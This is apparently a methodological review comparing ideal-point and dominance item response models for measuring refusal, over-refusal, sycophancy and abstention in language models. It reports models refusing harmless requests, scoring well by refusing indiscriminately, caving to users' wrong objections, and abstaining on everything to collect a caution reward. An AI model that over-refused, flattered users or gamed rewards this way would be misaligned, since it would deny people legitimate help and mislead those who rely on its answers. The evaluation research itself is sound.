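In *No Evidence of a Curvilinear Relation*, Nickel, Roberts and Chernyshenko (2019) looked for a point at which high conscientiousness becomes harmful to relationships, work or health. They found no evidence of one in four samples of 8,332, 2,136, 4,963 and 753 people. Chernyshenko was one of the three authors who called Likert's approach misguided in 2010, so a preference for dominance models can't explain the finding. The study isn't an exact replication, since it covered a much wider range of outcomes than supervisors' ratings.

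Other results are also mixed. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* describes a 2016 study by Carter and others in which ideal-point scoring found more curved relations between conscientiousness and well-being, and a 2018 study by Wiese and others that found no practical difference between ideal-point and dominance scoring. It also reports simulations by Cao and others that generated answers from an ideal-point process. In these simulations, ideal-point scoring detected curved relations more often and estimated them more accurately. Dominance scoring can therefore hide curved relations, but it is doubtful how much of the disagreement about conscientiousness this explains.

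### Adaptive tests that choose the wrong items

Under the two-parameter logistic model, the best next item in an adaptive test is one whose difficulty is close to the current estimate of the respondent's level. If a developer applied this rule to the locations of ideal-point items, the test would pick the least useful statement available, because a GGUM item is uninformative at its peak, where the respondent's location matches the item's. *The application of an unfolding model of the PIRT type* proves a similar result for another unfolding model, which it applies to statements about capital punishment. In that model, information is also a "bimodal function" of the distance between person and statement, with one high point on each side of the statement.

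If a program estimates a dominance curve for each statement, intermediate statements get nearly flat curves, so the program hardly ever chooses them. For a more extreme statement, the curve is roughly right below the point where agreement peaks and badly wrong above it.

A statement at 1 that follows the GGUM with a discrimination of 1 and a threshold of −1 has a dominance curve with a difficulty of 0, by the approximation for respondents below the peak. That curve predicts that a system with a caution of 3 should agree with a probability of 0.95, but the probability under the GGUM is 0.29. If the system disagrees, the program lowers its estimate of the system's caution and chooses a milder statement, perhaps one at 0 with a difficulty of −1. The dominance curve now predicts agreement with a probability of 0.98, when the GGUM probability is 0.12. Another disagreement lowers the estimate again,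 so the test keeps moving away from the statements that could have revealed the system's caution. A fixed questionnaire would at least have included them. These probabilities are calculated from the models and do not measure losses in a working adaptive test.

### The opposite error

An ideal-point model can also misrank people if their answers came from a dominance process. Suppose an investigator has placed a questionnaire's three statements at 1, 2 and 3 under the Gaussian model with a discrimination of 1. One respondent agrees with all three, so her most probable position is 2, in the middle of the statements she accepts. Another agrees only with the statement at 3. His most probable position is about 3.65, because under this model he most likely rejected the other two for being too mild. If agreement only rises with the trait, she probably has more of it than he does, but the model ranks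 him higher.

This matters for anyone who selects from the top of a ranking. Carter and colleagues note that their method, which combines GGUM scores with a curved prediction of performance, would not select people who answered "strongly agree" to everything. They suggest this could guard against applicants who exaggerate their virtues. But it would also exclude honest applicants who are very conscientious, which would be a mistake if very high conscientiousness does no harm.

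Ideal-point scoring can create curved relations as well as reveal them. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* reports that in 2017 Carter and others simulated answers from a dominance model, with no curved relation between trait and outcome, and scored them with an ideal-point model. The scoring often produced significant curvature. The review calls these Type 2 errors, which normally means missed effects, but it describes false positives. The false curves bent upwards, whereas the 2014 study found that good performance bent downwards at high conscientiousness, so this artefact doesn't account for the earlier result.

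Larger samples may reduce the danger. Cao and others later found in simulations that ideal-point models could match dominance models in power and accuracy with about 2,000 respondents, even on dominance data. Carter and colleagues estimate that the GGUM needs at least 750 respondents for a scale of 15 to 20 items. Samples of language models are usually far smaller, so an evaluator who chooses the GGUM because it can approximate a dominance model may not estimate either dominance or ideal-point curves accurately.

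The program may also fail to score some respondents. Ling and colleagues wanted to combine all eight of their scales but had GGUM scores on every scale for only 265 students. They also excluded several participants from later analyses because GGUM2004 had flagged their answers as invariant. A language model may well give the same answer throughout, and a sum score can still be computed when it does.

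### How often the choice matters

Across a whole sample, the two kinds of score usually agree closely. Carter and colleagues report correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 from a Dutch study of two personality scales, 0.85 for attitudes to work and 0.81 for a questionnaire on creative personality. In their own data, the GGUM scores correlated with average ratings at 0.82 in the first sample and 0.95 in the second. At a correlation of 0.98, changing the method makes little difference except at the extremes. At 0.81, about a third of the variation in one score is independent of the other, so some respondents away from the extremes will also change rank.

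It has been harder to show that GGUM scores predict other measures better than ordinary scores do. Ling and colleagues expected them to, but found no significant advantage. For example, a combined score for valuing closeness to others correlated with a separate measure of nurturing traits at 0.53 under the GGUM and 0.51 under ordinary scoring. But this comparison used 74 students, far too few to detect a small improvement. The orderliness study had a similar result, which is also limited because the researchers considered only straight-line relations.

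Much of the harm would not show up in such correlations anyway. Ling and colleagues expect sum scores to do more harm when a larger share of the items fold strongly, when the investigator is interested in extreme respondents, or when the outcome has a curved relation with the trait. Adding up questionnaire answers may do little harm when an evaluator compares the average caution of two groups of language models, but it could easily lead an evaluator to pick the wrong model as the most cautious. In the three-statement example, the system at 1 has the highest expected score of the six.

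## Refusal benchmarks fitted with ability models

Four studies from 2026 treat language models as test-takers and safe responses as correct answers. All four use the two-parameter logistic model (2PL), sometimes with extra terms. Their results are consistent with a refusal curve that only rises, but none of them tested for any other shape.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest study that fits ability models to refusal benchmarks. For each of 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks, they collected one response from each of up to 192 language models. Five of the benchmarks contain harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB). OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC covers health requests whose harmfulness depends on context. The researchers fitted a separate 2PL model to each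 benchmark, which gave each language model one ability estimate per benchmark. They then factor-analyzed the estimates for the 134 language models with complete scores.

### The over-refusal trade-off

One of the resulting factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. Language models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

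We should expect this if stricter systems refuse more of every kind of request, since HarmBench rewards refusals and OR-Bench-Hard rewards answers. The same opposition appeared when the researchers fitted a single dimension to all the items. The average loading, which shows how strongly and in which direction the items depend on the dimension, was 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

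An ideal-point model could produce loadings with the same signs if the peaks lay beyond the strictest and the most permissive language models in the sample. The loadings are also averages over hundreds of items, so a minority of items could have peaks that the averages don't show. Still, the loadings suggest that, for most requests, refusal rises across the range these systems cover.

The trade-off is far from complete, since a correlation of −0.77 accounts for 59 per cent of the variation in the scores, and one of −0.67 for only 45 per cent. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, and some may come from differences in how well systems tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no such correlation across its 21 models. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the studies, and the choice of harmless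 requests may matter more. The harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard look harmful, so a system can hardly become stricter about harmful requests without also refusing some of these harmless ones.

The correlations among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard are strong evidence against adding the three benchmarks into one safety score. They average −0.18, or 0.78 if OR-Bench-Hard is reversed so that a high score means more refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to estimate how models rank on the benchmarks' combined score. The rank correlation with the full score was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it.

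The reversed score is easier to estimate because its parts are consistent with one another, but it measures strictness, so a system that refused everything would rank first. An ordinary average of the eight benchmarks has the same defect in milder form, since five of them contain harmful requests and only OR-Bench-Hard penalises over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a system could raise its average by refusing indiscriminately. They recommend reporting separate abilities and justifying the weights in any combined score.

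Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, call the trait "latent safety ability". They fitted a 2PL model to each of six benchmarks, using between 29 and 82 language models per benchmark. None of the benchmarks measures over-refusal. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 adversarial prompts, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95 per cent of the time, but the estimated abilities of those 67 still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

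Spagliardi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the estimates separate systems whose raw scores look alike. Two systems with scores of 0.957 and 0.999, or about 43 unsafe responses against one, differ by nearly five units of ability. They may really differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. But the higher-scoring system might be better at recognising harm or might just refuse nearly everything, and a benchmark without harmless requests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

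The word "safety" is even less apt for WMDP, another of the six benchmarks, which asks multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons. Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe, so a system can gain "safety ability" by knowing less biology, which has little to do with a disposition to refuse. The 2PL also has the wrong shape here, because it lets the probability of a "safe" response approach one, but even a system with no knowledge will guess some answers correctly.

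Harmless requests can also end up in a benchmark of harmful ones. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts in each of ten languages. When they asked GPT-5.2 to rate the English prompts, it classed 45 of them (14.3 per cent) as benign or mostly harmless. One such prompt asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Their scale gives the highest score to a clear refusal and the lowest to step-by-step help with something harmful, and it has no grade for a useful answer to a harmless question. On harmless prompts, a high score may therefore reflect over-refusal.

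### Refusal across languages

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a failure in, say, Bengali comes from the system, the language or the particular prompt. They extended the 2PL to

P(safe) = logistic(a[(theta + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]).

Here theta is the system's general tendency to respond safely, and δ is its adjustment for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is b, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. As in the ordinary 2PL, the probability of a safe response always rises as theta rises.

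The study tested 61 configurations of 16 language models and ran every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the configurations, including all 16 configurations of Grok, failed most often in English, although safety is usually expected to be worst in languages with little training data. The versions of Grok without extended reasoning gave unsafe responses to 35.4 per cent of the English prompts and 18.8 per cent of the Bengali ones. Accounting for responses that showed Grok had not understood the language changed its failure rates by less than one percentage point.

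Translation errors explain some of the largest values of τ. For example, a question about how to hot-wire a car was translated into Bengali as a question about how to warm one up. Of the responses to it, 57 per cent were scored as unsafe, which made the prompt appear exceptionally difficult in the model. A system that took the translation literally may have been marked unsafe for answering a harmless question. Such errors seem to be exceptions, since translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ.

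### One dimension or several

Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety is mainly a single dimension. In their factor analysis of MultiJail, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, above the ratio of 3 they required. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline. They take the MultiJail result to mean that language models refuse different kinds of harm "primarily through a shared mechanism".

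The correlations don't establish that the categories share a mechanism. If some developers train their systems more heavily to refuse in every category, the categories will correlate across systems even if each has its own mechanism. The sample is also closer to 16 independent systems than 61, because many are configurations of the same language model. These configurations differed in theta by only 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for pairs of different language models with nearly equal failure rates. However, the ranking barely changed when the researchers kept only one configuration of each model.

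Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reach a different conclusion. One factor explains 47 per cent of the variation in their ability estimates, two explain 69 per cent and three explain 77 per cent. They settled on three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness (TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer) and contextual harm (AdvBench and Health-ORSC). They are confident only that there are at least two, because their criteria give conflicting results on the third. When they fitted multidimensional models directly to the items, for example, predictions for new language models kept improving up to four dimensions, but two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity more heavily.

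Both conclusions can be right because the benchmarks differ so much. MultiJail contains prompts intended to be harmful, and one judge scores the responses. The eight benchmarks also cover over-refusal and truthfulness, and there is little reason to expect these to lie on the same dimension as readiness to refuse harmful requests.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the responses of 81 language models to 398 items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three other sets of harmful requests on the leaderboard were unsuitable because nearly all the language models passed nearly all the items. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 0.67.

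The items fall into three groups: 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues compared models with one dimension for all the items against models with a separate but correlated dimension for each group. They fitted each model to 80 per cent of the responses and used it to predict the rest, and repeated this with five different splits.

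They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the response that occurred. Lower values are better. Predicting a pass with probability 0.67 every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The table also includes the Rasch model, which is a 2PL with the same discrimination for every item, and the three-parameter model, which adds a floor to the curve.

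| Response model | One dimension | Three named dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 0.330 | 0.263 |
| 2PL | 0.470 | 0.258 |
| Three-parameter | 0.322 | 0.261 |

The 0.470 is an outlier, so the 2PL result is not the overwhelming evidence for three dimensions that it appears to be. The Rasch model is a special case of the 2PL, so the best-fitting 2PL must describe the data used to fit it at least as well. But the published fit statistics imply that the one-dimensional 2PL described those data worse, with a log-loss of about 0.47 compared with 0.31 for the Rasch model. The fitting program, or the assumptions built into it, must have kept the 2PL far from its best fit.

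Stewart and colleagues also make a fairer comparison, between the three-dimensional 2PL and the strongest one-dimensional model, which reduces the improvement from 0.212 to 0.064. The smaller improvement appeared in all five splits, and the two Rasch models differ by about the same amount. One dimension therefore does seem to be too few, although the evidence is much weaker than the 2PL figures suggest.

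Much of the extra structure comes from the copyright items. The dimensions for direct and embedded requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the system memorised it, so a system may pass without any inclination to refuse. When they reran the comparison without these items, a model with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.293 and a model with two had 0.278. They take this as evidence of some remaining structure, but not proof of two distinct tendencies.

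The subject of the request seems to matter less. Dividing HarmBench into seven subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation, gave a log-loss of 0.255, hardly better than with the three groups. Apart from copyright, the areas mostly correlated with one another at between 0.65 and 0.85. This broadly fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that language models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse others.

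### Where extra dimensions can come from

The best-tested explanation for the extra dimensions is that the items contain different kinds of request. Stewart and colleagues specified their three groups of items in advance, and using these groups improved the predictions. They also compared 21 OpenAI systems with 11 Anthropic systems at the same estimated level of refusal. With a single dimension, their main test found 13 items on which the two developers' systems differed. When they estimated refusal separately for each group of items, the test found only one. A single score may therefore have made differences between kinds of request look like quirks of individual items. Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate estimates could also have absorbed real differences between the developers.

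Scoring errors by the judges are harder to rule out. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the three factors coincide with differences in how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored all four benchmarks on the refusal factor. The two benchmarks on the contextual harm factor are the only two scored by string matching, which searches the response for set phrases. On the truthfulness factor, a trained classifier scored Do-Not-Answer and an automatic measure of text similarity scored TruthfulQA.

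This may be a coincidence, but it could explain some odd groupings. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench shares one with Health-ORSC instead of HarmBench. If some systems tend to refuse in words that the string matching misses, they will lose points on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the two scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to harm. Scoring the same responses by several methods would show how much the scoring method affects the groupings, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only the method prescribed for each benchmark.

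Random scoring errors weaken correlations, so they would not create a factor, but they can be large. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same systems again, the typical system's score changed on 2.8 per cent of the Do-Not-Answer items and 25 per cent of the TruthfulQA items. Some of these changes came from differences in the responses, not from scoring errors.

Zhang and colleagues compared three judges on 9,450 responses and found substantial agreement. For one Grok configuration, replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude as the judge raised the failure rate from 28.8 to 32.7 per cent. Neither they nor Stewart and colleagues tested whether the number of dimensions depends on the judge. Stewart and colleagues note that HarmBench's original classifier might have produced a different structure from the two language models they used as judges.

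Two of the studies tested whether a floor on the curve could explain poor fit. On a refusal test, a floor could represent a judge that passes some responses however strict the system is. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, after a penalty for complexity, a floor improved the fit only on HarmBench, and they suggest that lenient judging is the reason. In the audit by Stewart and colleagues, adding a floor to the three-dimensional model made its predictions slightly worse. A floor may exist for some items, but it doesn't remove the need for more than one dimension.

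None of the four studies reports fitting an unfolding model, and their comparisons included only dominance models, so they didn't test whether some of the extra structure comes from response curves that peak. The spurious second factor that Davison described is uncorrelated with the first, so the correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Still, truthfulness is different enough from refusal that a separate trait is the more natural explanation.

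We can expect few peaks in these data because harmful requests are one-sided items, which a system fails only by being too permissive. The researchers also converted graded scores to binary ones in a way that keeps the curve rising. Stewart and colleagues counted only a perfect score from both judges as a pass, and Zhang and colleagues combined refusals with responses that decline the harmful part and give only general information.

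Health-ORSC might be an exception. According to its full title, it measures over-refusal and "safety completion", and a safe but helpful answer lies between full compliance and outright refusal. If the scoring rewards such answers, the chance of a 1 could peak at moderate strictness. If the string matching detects only refusals, there would be no peak.

Spagliardi and colleagues offer some evidence that their models fit. For each item, they compared the share of safe responses predicted by the 2PL with the actual share, and the typical error was at most 0.04. From this and the close agreement between ability estimates and raw scores, they conclude that the assumptions of item response theory appear reasonable. But the 2PL has a separate location for each item, so it can match the item's overall pass rate almost regardless of the true shape of the curve. If only moderately strict systems passed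 an item, a nearly flat 2PL curve could still predict the right share. They also acknowledge that they tested the predictions on the same responses they had used to fit the model.

### Why the researchers chose the 2PL

All four teams preferred the 2PL because it fit better or was more practical. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. But on seven of them, the simpler model scored better on one criterion that heavily penalizes complexity. They attribute this to the penalty for hundreds of extra parameters when there are only about 170 language models.

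Zhang and colleagues found that the 2PL fitted better than a model with equal discriminations. They also tried the graded response model, but most responses received the highest or lowest grade, so keeping the middle grades hardly changed the ranking. Stewart and colleagues chose the simpler binary model because they had fewer language models than items, and a graded model would have added several thresholds per item.

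Spagliardi and colleagues chose the 2PL because it was well studied and easy to compute. They took four sets of responses from HELM Safety and spent about $100 to run 29 language models on the other two benchmarks. The analysis took one to two hours on ordinary processors. They wanted to make evaluation cheaper, and on AIR-Bench 2024, a ranking based on six adaptively chosen items had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking based on all 5,694. That is a real saving, but a short test that reproduces a ranking also reproduces its flaws. Spagliardi and colleagues also say that safety may not be a single trait.

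These are sensible reasons for preferring the 2PL to other dominance models. They don't address whether the curve should have a peak.

The small number of language models makes even the 2PL hard to fit. Suppose five systems are one unit above an item's location and all pass, while five are one unit below it and all fail. The probability of this pattern is 0.04 with a discrimination of 1, 0.28 with a discrimination of 2, and 0.94 with a discrimination of 5. Maximum-likelihood estimation will therefore keep increasing the discrimination without limit. In a small sample, many items will separate the systems this neatly by chance.

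Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by randomly splitting their language models into two halves and fitting the 2PL to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half and compared these values with the same items' discriminations in the second. On average, the items kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38 per cent on HarmBench. The researchers then regularised the fits with prior distributions that make extreme values less plausible. This raised the figures to 68 and 76 per cent, a large improvement, but the discriminations of the top-ranked items were still overestimated.

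Zhang and colleagues report much higher stability, with a correlation of 0.975 between prompt difficulties estimated from separate groups of runs. All the runs came from the same 61 configurations, so the result shows that ten runs are enough to average out most of the randomness in the responses, but not whether other language models would give the same difficulties. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the population of language models used to estimate them. Researchers with reliable parameters can also use fit statistics to flag language models whose responses look unusual.

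An unfolding model would be even harder to fit, since the largest of these samples is far below the 750 respondents that Carter and colleagues recommend for the GGUM. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had trouble fitting a four-parameter dominance model to only about 170 language models. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model, which is a special case of it, so the program must have failed to find the best solution.

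Selecting items for short tests may make peaks harder to find. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues both favour the items that are most informative under the 2PL, and these would rarely include an item that only moderately strict systems pass. Likert's method removed intermediate statements in a similar way. If evaluators rely on these shorter benchmarks, a dominance model will probably fit them well, partly because the items were chosen with one.

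## Deference, caution and self-description in language models

A model can score well on a deference test by never changing its answer if the user is always wrong, and on a caution test by never answering if every question is unanswerable. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid both problems by measuring opposite errors in the same system. As with refusal, a single trait with rising and falling curves may be enough if one error always increases as the other decreases, but not if both can decrease together.

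### Yielding to wrong users and to right ones

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user objected without giving a reason, and the model wrote a reply and then chose again. Lee counted how often a model gave up a right answer, usually called caving, and how often it corrected a wrong one.

Lee then tried to reduce caving by adding a fixed vector to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B. At one strength, caving fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but correction also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, and accuracy didn't change. An evaluator who measured only caving would have missed the drop in correction. One rising curve explains this result well. The vector lowered the model's tendency to change its answer, so the model kept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

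In that experiment the model had to choose again immediately, without reasoning. The results looked different when Lee varied the length of the reply in tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Questions | Longest reply | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Change in accuracy |
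|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies seem mainly to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is closer to an ability than to deference. The log odds of correction rose by 1.69 on MMLU and 1.29 on ARC-Challenge, while the log odds of caving rose by only 0.54 on MMLU and did not change on ARC-Challenge. If the model had just become more deferential, both should have risen by similar amounts. The gap between the two log odds, which works like discriminability in signal detection theory, grew by more than 1 on both benchmarks.

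Lee goes further and argues that caving and correction become separate tendencies once the model can finish reasoning. Part of the evidence comes from a classifier that uses the model's internal activity just before the reply. Lee trained it to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, then used it to predict which right answers the model would give up. It improved on predictions based on the model's confidence only when replies were short. Its failure to do so for long replies is weak evidence for two tendencies, because a long reply may affect whether the model changes its answer in ways that nobody could have predicted from the earlier activity.

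Objections raise a model's overall accuracy when they lead it to correct more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. If a is the initial accuracy, k the caving rate and c the correction rate, accuracy changes by (1 − a)c − ak, so objections help when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies on MMLU, that limit is 76 per cent, well above its initial accuracy of 66 per cent, so objections helped. For OLMo-2 7B on ARC-Challenge, the limit was 74.2 per cent and the initial accuracy was 76.6 per cent. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although a loss that small could be chance.

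*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted a user's suggestion with how often they adopted one from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. The model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and on those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and the trustworthy source's 27 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 appears far less sycophantic, but it also failed to adopt most of the suggestions from trustworthy sources.

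Prompts and steering vectors meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. A single readiness to update would produce this pattern. But the gap between source and user was 0.3 in log odds for Opus 5 and 2.6 for Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5 was both more deferential and more responsive to who was speaking. A two-parameter logistic model could account for the difference by giving the source's suggestions a steeper curve, but two models are too few to tell whether that's right.

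The better evidence for a shared trait comes from an intervention. In two open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero 1,000 weights that supported yielding to users. The models then also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources, while their results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of yielding to reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when they repeated the original selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore depend on some of the same weights, but probably not all.

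Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested agreement with a statement and, separately, with its opposite. On topics such as cats versus dogs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with whichever side the user took about 93 per cent of the time. A vector intended to reduce sycophancy cut this agreement by 89 per cent. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent in the same comparison and 20 per cent in another. Agreement with the true statements started at about 96 per cent, so the shift in log odds seen on matters of taste would have nearly eliminated it. The vector lowered a general tendency to agree, but agreement about matters of taste depended on that tendency much more than agreement about facts did.

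An intervention can make models less likely to follow unsupported claims without making them less responsive to evidence. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, had a model mark which words in a prompt were user pressure and which were relevant information, then reduced its attention to the pressure and increased its attention to the information. Averaged over five models, the models followed unsupported claims 18.8 percentage points less often than with the best rival method. When a prompt contained both pressure and information, they adopted the answer supported by the information 5.5 points more often.

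A single deference trait can't produce both improvements, since less deference should also mean less updating. But the improvements don't require two traits either, because the method helps the model tell pressure from information. The benchmark also counts a model as stubborn if it keeps a true answer when the supplied passage has been altered to support a false one, though some evaluators would call keeping it the right response.

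*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly, with a hesitant user now suggesting the right answer. It found that training models to be sceptical of users could make them reject correct suggestions. On LLaMA2, step-by-step reasoning accepted 75.2 per cent of the correct suggestions but gave poor protection against false ones. The paper's proposed method accepted 72.1 per cent and resisted false suggestions much better. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that, in systems that store what users have said, accurate memories corrected wrong answers as readily as inaccurate memories made right answers wrong.

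Most of these results fit a model with one rising curve and opposed items, plus a separate ability to judge when an objection deserves weight. None of them could have shown a single-peaked item, because in each case the user or source was either right or wrong.

### Answering the unknowable and declining the knowable

Caution about facts shows the same trade-off. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on one task of the HalluLens benchmark but refused 56.77 per cent of the answerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compared training methods on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The method with the highest recall (the share of unanswerable questions it declined) also had the lowest precision (the share of its refusals that were correct).

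Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, deliberately varied a model's caution. They gave it a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and c for "I don't know". They trained the same model with five values of c between 0 and 0.8 and paired each value with a different instruction in the prompt. The instructions ranged from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses.

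On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and right answers by only 3.1 points. About 96 per cent of the additional abstentions therefore replaced wrong answers. If the model had abstained at random, the share would have been about 79 per cent, because most answers were wrong to begin with. A rising curve for abstention fits these figures if the curve for problems the model can solve lies much further to the right than the curve for problems it can't.

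Ordinary training on the same rewards could go badly wrong. A model whose chance of being right is below c earns more by abstaining, and once it abstains from everything it has no successes left to learn from. With c at 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B ended up abstaining on every training problem. The method that Arora and colleagues propose maximises

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)),

which falls without limit as right answers disappear. With this objective, the same model reached 21 per cent right answers and 58 per cent abstentions.

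They also saw the opposite failure in a maze task. The agent never retreated to a safe square when the reward for doing so was 0.1, and always retreated when it was 0.3 or more. If training often pushes systems to one extreme or the other, a sample of trained systems may contain few moderate ones, and a peak in the middle would be hard to see.

Their Minesweeper experiment comes closest to a single-peaked item. The agent could lose a game through too little caution, by hitting a mine, or run out of time through too much, by making safe but useless moves. With c at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, it completed 67.4, 66.0, 77.4 and 73.6 per cent of 500 games, respectively. Ordinary training with c at 0.5 produced an agent that never took a risk and never finished a game.

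That looks like a peak at moderate caution. The choice of games could explain the fall to 73.6 per cent, but the rise to 77.4 per cent is too large for that. Each setting also had its own training run, so the agents may differ in skill as well as caution. Arora and colleagues suggest that rewarding safe play led the agent to positions that were easier to win, which would be a gain in skill.

They also tried their mathematics model on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They scored it by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. F1 rose from 0.472 at a c of 0.2 to 0.677 at 0.8, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model of similar size scored 0.590. I doubt their claim that a model cannot do well on the benchmark by abstaining indiscriminately. About 44.7 per cent of their questions were unanswerable,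 so a system that always abstained would have a precision of 0.447 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.62. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages over datasets, but much of the improvement could come from abstaining more often rather than from better recognising which questions are unanswerable.

Other training results are harder to explain by caution alone. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (2026) trained a model to decline when compression had removed the evidence for an answer from its working memory. Confident wrong answers fell from 232 to 7, and the number of answerable questions it got right did not fall. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2 per cent of PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. It answered about 18 per cent of all the questions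 correctly, slightly fewer than before. The first model must have become better at recognising what it could answer. The second probably also became more cautious, since it lost some right answers.

Caution about facts is less clearly one trait. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse questions that had led them to invent answers. When trained on one kind of invention, LLaMA refused 82 per cent of new cases of that kind. When trained on another kind, for which its internal activity varied from subject to subject, it refused only 33 per cent. *AbstentionBench* found that models abstained almost perfectly on one dataset of unknowable questions but almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models did hardly any better on average.

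Differences in how easily a model recognises each kind of question might explain all of this without a second kind of caution. But a single score for caution would hide the fact that models which answered more questions correctly abstained better on underspecified mathematics problems and worse on questions about events after their training data ended.

### Does a language model compare a statement with itself?

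The ideal-point account of questionnaires assumes that respondents compare each statement with their own level of the trait being measured. A language model might instead agree because the statement sounds sensible, because assistants in its training data usually say yes, or because it tends to choose high numbers on a rating scale.

The comparison would be more credible if a model rejected strong statements on both sides of the one it accepts, and if its answers changed as predicted when its level of the trait changed. The five settings that Arora and colleagues trained would be convenient for testing this. As the setting became more cautious, agreement with "I give my best guess and say how sure I am" should rise and then fall, while agreement with "I answer only when I am certain" should keep rising. The model's answers would also have to match its behavior, since a prompt that asks for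 caution could change the questionnaire answers without changing what the model does.

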